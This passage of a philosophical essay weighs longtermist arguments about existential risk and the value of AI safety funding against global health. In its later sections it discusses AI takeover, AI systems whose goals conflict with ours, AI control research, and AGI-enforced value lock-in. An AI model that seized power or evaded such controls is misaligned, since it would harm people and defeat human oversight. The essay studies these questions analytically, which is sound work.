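In the generous case, however, the risk is 1% per million years (an r of 10^-8), and about 1% of the research's value comes after the first billion years. That 1% is about 4 × 10^13 healthy years. Multiplied by Schwitzgebel's 1% chance of lasting safety, it is still about forty million times the benefit of the public health programmes. The same assumptions imply about 5 × 10^29 lives after the first billion years, so the figure of 10^30 is not arbitrary. But they require people to settle stars up to a hundred million light years away, and Tarsney's figures overstate the number of stars at such distances.

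Tarsney also shows that the longtermist needs little confidence. If we give a one-in-a-thousand chance to settling the stars, and a one-in-a-thousand chance to r then being at most one in a million, the research is at least 47 times as valuable as public health. A referee suggested that the chance of faster and far more populous settlement might be as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney thought this overconfident, but admitted that such judgements are partly subjective.

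He worries more that the research's advantage may depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10^-18 or less. Someone who refuses to act on such small probabilities can reject the longtermist's conclusion, but they are then objecting to maximising expected value. Schwitzgebel instead claims that the expected value is small.

### What usually lasts

Thorstad asks how often an action's expected long-term benefits exceed the expected short-term effects of every available option. He thinks three things make this rare.

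The first, which he calls rapid diminution, occurs when the probability of an effect falls faster than its size grows. If an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of a benefit above fifty lives is less than one in a million, and astronomical benefits are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the action's expected value.

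Thorstad's evidence comes from persistence studies, which look for lasting effects of historical events and often find that the effects have faded. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, there were no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit most and least heavily. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Apparent exceptions include the plough's effect on the division of labour between men and women, and the slave trade's effect on trust in parts of Africa. He regards these as rare and disputed, and notes that most such events also had short-term effects of comparable importance.

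These findings are a good reason to doubt that a reform or a new institution will shape the distant future. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because cities recover when survivors rebuild them, and extinction would leave no survivors. Thorstad himself points out that not being extinct is a state that can last for a very long time.

The second is washing out, by which Thorstad means that possible good and bad effects largely cancel in expectation. A careless driver might hit the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent. If we start with no idea whether an action's long-term effects are good, a noisy forecast should move us only a little. In one model he describes, we multiply the forecast by

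1 / (1 + variance of the errors / variance of the effects)

so if the errors have 99 times the variance of the effects, a forecast gain of 100 lives counts as one. Thorstad finds that forecasts over 20 or 30 years have a mixed record, and he knows of no studies of forecasts over centuries outside narrow scientific fields. Still, a fixed multiplier can't make a large enough forecast negligible. The errors would have to grow along with the stakes.

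The third is option unawareness. There may be seventeen children whose treatment against blindness, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve the world's future. But a donor with $5,000 has no idea who they are and in practice is choosing among half a dozen charities.

Thorstad accepts that the US Congress's decision to fund the Space Guard Survey in the 1990s may have avoided all three problems. The survey cost $70 million and has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth about once every 600,000 years. Astronomers can predict such impacts unusually well, preventing extinction could have lasting effects, and Congress knew of a workable option.

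In a footnote, Thorstad discusses Schwitzgebel under washing out. He describes an extreme view on which even ordinary actions have huge long-term effects, but our uncertainty about them is so symmetrical that their expected value is small. Thorstad says he doesn't hold this view, but that it would also limit longtermism. His description roughly fits Schwitzgebel's Cluelessness Argument but leaves out the Negligibility Argument, which is much closer to Thorstad's own idea of rapid diminution.

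### Why constant danger makes safety worth less

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that high existential risk usually makes reducing that risk less valuable. Longtermists often draw the opposite conclusion, that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable because the risk is high.

Suppose that every century of human life is worth v and has the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

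v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

which is only four centuries' worth if the risk is 20%, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival secures this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

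and the level of risk has cancelled out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Even removing it completely is worth only one century.

Growth raises these values most when risk is already low. If the value of each century grows with the cube of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 75 billion times as much when it is 0.02%.

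A longtermist who thinks the risk is high therefore needs it to fall soon and by a lot. Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries, and the future after that is worth V. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then mainly fr(1 − r)^(N−1)V. The table, from *High risk, low reward*, shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. It assumes that risk is 20% per century until the danger passes and that every century is equally valuable.

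| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none sufficient. Humanity might become wiser and more united. But uniting everyone would make the group a government cares about at most twenty times larger if its country already holds at least 5% of the world's population, as India and China do. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as in an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Thorstad objects that the greatest risks come from technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Settling space would protect us from natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk from these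 at one in ten thousand this century, out of a total risk of one in six.

### Is a small credence enough?

Chappell replied in *X-risk agnosticism* (2023) that constant risk is only one possibility, and that we should also give some credence to the possibility that the dangerous period will end. It could end either because people spread too widely among the stars for one disaster to reach them all, or because safe AI strengthens our defences more than our weapons. He thought Thorstad was far too confident that interstellar settlement could not happen within two thousand years. In a later passage that Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Chappell writes that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" makes the stakes high in expectation.

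This is correct, but a 1% credence isn't always enough to produce an astronomical benefit. The best case in the table is worth 160 centuries, so a 1% credence in it adds 1.6 centuries to the 0.1 that we get from constant risk. That is a large increase, but for an astronomical one Chappell also needs the later risk to be much lower than 0.01% per century, or the population to become much larger.

Thorstad objects that surprising claims need extensive argument, and that longtermists can't supply it by assigning the claims a probability. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's own conclusion requires the odds of nearly eliminating existential risk to be extremely low. Chappell's side has the better case. Thorstad gives good reasons for a low credence in lasting safety, but with Tarsney's settlement figures and a later risk of 1% per million years, the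 value beyond the first billion years would be less than that of the public health programmes only if that credence were below about one in four billion. Doubts about wisdom, wealth and space travel don't justify a credence that low.

Schwitzgebel credits Thorstad with the point that probabilities compound over time, and both think longtermists have too little evidence for lasting safety. But Thorstad argues only that long-term benefits seldom dominate a decision, not that they should never count, and he allows that reducing existential risk may still be quite valuable. He also sets no date after which effects stop mattering. His doubts about persistence and forecasting apply within decades or centuries, whereas Schwitzgebel's thesis covers only what happens after the first billion years. Thorstad's doubts therefore more directly challenge longtermists who, like Tarsney, may expect most of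 the benefit within the first few million years.

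## Should reducing AI risk still be a priority if the argument is right?

Schwitzgebel thinks reducing AI risk should still be a priority because of what AI could do to our grandchildren and, more conjecturally, to people living six hundred years from now. He prefers to plan for the medium term, which runs from decades to several hundred years and tentatively to a thousand. Some of his doubts about the far future don't apply on that scale. Dolphins and bonobos won't build civilisations in the next thousand years without human help, and a nuclear war would plausibly be bad on balance. He also thinks the measures MacAskill and Ord recommend are plausibly good over a thousand years, so he can support them without relying on their effects over a billion.

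Schwitzgebel's case for AI safety rests mostly on the next few generations, because he doesn't claim to see a thousand years ahead clearly. He asks us to imagine a medieval scholar trying to predict what new farming methods, or the Song dynasty's reunification of China, would have done for the world by now. Predicting what AI will have done by the year 3000 looks about as hard.

### Why not use the far future to break ties?

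Schwitzgebel would ignore the billion-year future even when two AI policies are otherwise equally good, because he thinks reasoning about it has drawbacks. It takes effort, and if getting the answer right is worth a quadrillionth of a life, it may not be worth a millisecond of thought. (A quadrillionth of an eighty-year life is about 2.5 microseconds.) It can encourage bad habits, such as authoritarian fantasies, self-indulgent rationalisation and neglect of people who are already suffering. It also adds error. The accuracy of expert forecasts of politics and economics falls towards chance within five to ten years, so if we change a decision because of a billion-year forecast, we are probably making a mistake out of overconfidence. Resolving to be modest doesn't help much, because people are poor judges of their own bias.

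If two policies are exactly tied for the next billion years, choosing between them on a mistaken forecast loses nothing during that time. The argument from effort works only if the benefit is tiny, which is doubtful for extinction if humanity might spread to other stars. The worry about habits is more convincing. Real options are almost never exactly equal, and people who are allowed to use far-future forecasts to break ties will be tempted to see ties where there are none. That is a good reason to ignore such forecasts as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that they are worthless.

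### What one project is worth

A project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive today. About 130 million people are born each year. If that rate holds for a thousand years and nothing else kills us first, counting those 130 billion people adds another 130 expected lives. Using the count of 10^18 from *Against Longtermism*, the project saves a billion lives in expectation.

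Thorstad put the price of saving a life today at $5,000 in an interview recorded in October 2025 with Jacob Haimes, host of the *Into AI Safety* podcast. At that price, the project is worth the following amounts.

| Lives counted | Expected lives saved | Worth paying up to |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 | $40,000 |
| Also births over 1,000 years | about 140 | $700,000 |
| Also births over 10,000 years | about 1,300 | $6.5 million |
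| Also births over a million years | about 130,000 | $650 million |
| The 10^18 count | 1 billion | $5 trillion |

The 10^18 count covers much less than a billion years, so only Schwitzgebel's more tentative belief in an earlier limit can reduce the $5 trillion to $700,000. He suggests ten thousand, a million and ten million years as possible limits, and the project is worth about a thousand times as much with a ten-million-year limit as with a ten-thousand-year one.

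The choice of horizon matters most for projects that change the risk very little. A donor with $1 million could save 200 lives through health charities. If we count only people alive now, AI safety does better only if the money cuts extinction risk by at least 25 in a billion. If we include a thousand years of births, a cut of 1.5 in a billion is enough, and if we count 10^18 lives, 2 × 10^-16 is enough. Tarsney's cautious estimate for pandemic research was a cut of 2 × 10^-14 per million dollars. A project that effective is a hundred times better than health charities on the 10^18 count, but tens of thousands of times worse over a thousand years.

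The time horizon also changes how much we should give up to delay AI. Suppose a one-year delay would lead to six million deaths, about a tenth of the number of people who die each year, because new medicines would arrive later. People now alive would gain from the delay if it cut extinction risk by more than 0.075 percentage points. If we count births over the next thousand years, about 0.004 points would be enough. If we count 10^18 lives, a reduction of six in a trillion would be enough, so almost any delay that reduced the risk would be worthwhile.

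Large risks within the next few decades are a priority whether or not the washout argument is right. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. Halving that risk would save 40 million expected lives, worth $200 billion at $5,000 a life, without counting anyone born in the future. Haimes estimates that AI safety received about $180 million in 2024. At the same value per life, spending that much is worthwhile for people now alive if it cuts extinction risk by 4.5 in a million.

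### Could AI make our influence last?

Value lock-in, in which one set of values gains lasting control of the future, is the strongest candidate for an exception to Schwitzgebel's thesis. He accepts that we might use AI to build a world government that keeps our present values for a billion years, but thinks this somewhat less likely than settling other stars. An inflexible system might not cope with problems its designers didn't foresee. And if our descendants have the creativity and intelligence that longtermists want to preserve, he doubts we could bind them to our values forever.

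MacAskill argues the opposite in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. The power trains an AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as ours) to understand and enforce the constitution, and designs all military and police robots to obey the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn, it reloads the original AGI to check that their goals haven't drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

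He thinks other technologies could have similar effects. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might not even need to watch their citizens, because most future minds will probably be AIs, and their makers can choose what the AIs want.

Designed minds are a serious answer to Schwitzgebel's doubt about our descendants, because they could be highly creative about how to pursue their goals without ever wanting different ones. His worry about inflexibility is harder to answer. MacAskill expects advanced technology to leave fewer surprises, and the values he has in mind may include a procedure for revising them. But the more a system can revise its values, the less we can predict what it will be doing in a billion years.

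Lock-in would also weaken the Negligibility Argument, which relies on multiplying a long series of separate chances of failure. A system that repairs itself might avoid most of these risks. To have a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, it would need a failure risk of no more than about 0.07% per million years. No human institution has lasted long enough to show whether that is possible.

MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen. In a forum post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years. In the Forethought essay, he estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, mostly in ways other than extinction or AI takeover.

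He also points out that an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation. This is awkward for longtermists who think we can predict the far-future effects of extinction but of nothing else. To call the AI's takeover bad for the far future, they have to judge that its civilisation would be worse than ours, which is the kind of judgement they think we can't make. Even human extinction might not leave our region of space empty. MacAskill thinks another intelligent species would probably evolve on Earth and that, if none did, aliens would have about an even chance of settling the region. If their civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction loses about three quarters of its far-future value.

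The medium-term view doesn't require any of these comparisons. An AI takeover that kills eight billion people is terrible for them, whatever the AI builds afterwards. An AI-enforced dictatorship would harm people for centuries before it had any billion-year effects. Schwitzgebel can therefore support most of the precautions MacAskill argues for. The two philosophers would disagree about cases where little harm is visible in the medium term, such as a comfortable society that designs its successors to share its moral mistakes.

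### Can we tell whether AI safety work helps?

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubts that we can know whether AI safety work is good for the world as a whole. In a June 2026 summary of his argument, he says that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate that action higher. We have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. He thinks it is, partly because some of the possibilities that matter most have never occurred to us, a problem he calls unawareness.

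DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in check even if their goals conflict with ours. Suppose this work makes a future run by rogue AIs 2 percentage points less likely and one run by benevolent humans 1 point more likely. Malevolent humans gain 0.1 points, and all other futures gain 0.9. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the work's expected value is

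−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 = +0.0058

but if the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. DiGiovanni says openly that he made the numbers up. He thinks we have no good reason to narrow the range enough to settle whether the work does good.

The results depend heavily on the value of 0.7 given to a future run by rogue AIs, which includes whatever value their civilisation might have across space and time. If the takeover kills everyone, that future is worth nothing to people now alive or to the descendants they would have had. With 0 in place of 0.7, both results are positive, at 0.0198 and 0.0018. A medium-term view therefore avoids having to compare human and AI civilisations, at least for takeovers that leave no survivors.

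It still leaves open whether the work reduces the risk. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, AI control makes a rogue-AI future half a percentage point more likely, which could happen if it made companies complacent. In *Quotes*, he collects similar worries from people in the field. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, suggests that research on making AI follow human intentions could create a false sense of security. In the same conversation, the podcast host Rob Wiblin adds that a group of people might use such research to seize power. The policy researcher Helen Toner notes that a few AI companies may be easier to regulate than many, but that this leaves a very powerful technology in few hands. Another contributor argues that fixing the problems company leaders can already see may lead them to release dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time for problems they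 can't see.

These harms would arrive within years or decades, so they count against Schwitzgebel's case as well as the longtermist's. If a project has a 55% chance of lowering extinction risk by one in a billion and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, it saves on average 0.8 of a life among people now alive, instead of the eight it would save if it were certain to lower the risk. But we can at least study such harms, for instance by finding out whether companies delay a release after a failed safety test.

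In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, offering up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution (PhilEvents, *CFP*, 2026). It drew 76 essays, but the judges withheld the $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). This is weak evidence for the argument, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had written with him about cluelessness.

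DiGiovanni represents our beliefs by a set of probability functions, and lets us prefer one action to another only if it does better on every function in the set. Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, pointed out that if an action isn't the best on any of these functions, then under standard assumptions some random mixture of the alternatives does better on all of them, so we can still rule out some actions. One judge, in the published comments, called this neat but doubted that it gives much guidance. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, where leaving to campaign for a pause does better.

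Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that a single function that ranks the options differently can eliminate a clear preference, and proposed degrees of preference instead. This objection seems the more damaging one when DiGiovanni's rule is applied to AI safety. Almost any set broad enough to reflect our ignorance will contain a function on which a given project backfires. Under the rule, that one function is enough to rule out a preference for the project, however much evidence supports the others.

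### May we keep the near effects and ignore the rest?

Schwitzgebel's position requires that our ignorance of far-future effects doesn't cancel the reasons that near-term effects give us. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) offer a principle that would justify this, and argue that the principle favours near-term work over longtermism.

In a forum post, Clifton illustrates bracketing with a choice between buying malaria nets and granting a sick child's wish. We can't say which does more good over all time, but we know that the nets do more for the people directly affected. To bracket, we find a group for which we can compare the two options, but which we can't enlarge without losing the ability to compare them. We then choose the better option for that group. If there are several such groups, we rank one option above another only if it is better for all of them.

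Clifton acknowledges that the principle has problems. The groups might consist of people or of regions of space and time. Regions seem to give clearer guidance, but it is hard to see why they should matter morally. Bracketing can also produce circular rankings. Suppose that in one region A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, but we are clueless about both comparisons once we include a second region. If C is better than A by between 6 and 8 across both regions, bracketing ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Clifton thinks a suitable choice rule can handle such cases. Schwitzgebel could use bracketing to set aside distant periods, but he couldn't use it to determine where the medium term ends.

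The argument also doesn't automatically favour malaria nets over AI safety. A commenter on the post pointed out that many people who worry about AI expect it to kill the recipients of the nets soon, which would make extinction a near-term effect. Another replied that we would still need to show that a particular project lowers the risk, and does so more cheaply than the alternatives. I think that is the right test. If we count only people now alive, a project meets the standard above if it cuts the risk by at least 25 in a billion for each million dollars.

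### Where Thorstad puts AI risk

Thorstad would fund the nets first. He told Haimes that longtermists have exaggerated several existential risks, and he named AI first. He thinks they lack good reason to expect radically superintelligent AI soon. He also objects to the claim that if AI doesn't kill us, it will protect us from every later danger. He thinks this claim relies on the same unsupported forecast. He wants donors to spend less on existential risk and more on poverty and disease. More than a million people a year die of tropical diseases that we already know how to prevent.

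Schwitzgebel is concerned about AI's military uses and about governments stealing information on a massive scale, and he complains that work on extinction has taken over the term "AI safety". He has also become more worried about authoritarianism, but thinks we can oppose it without stories about hypothetical futures.

AI has advanced quickly since that interview, so his doubts about the pace of progress are less persuasive now. His comparison with global health also depends on how large the risk is and how much money can reduce it. Suppose $1.8 billion, which is ten years of AI safety funding at the 2024 level, removes a hundredth of the extinction risk from AI. If that risk is 1%, the money saves 800,000 people now alive in expectation, at $2,250 each, which is less than half of Thorstad's figure for the cost of saving a life. If the risk is 0.1%, each life costs $22,500, and health charities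 save more lives per dollar. Including people born over the next thousand years would lower that cost to about $1,300, so at this level of risk, the choice between AI safety and global health depends on how much of the medium term we count.
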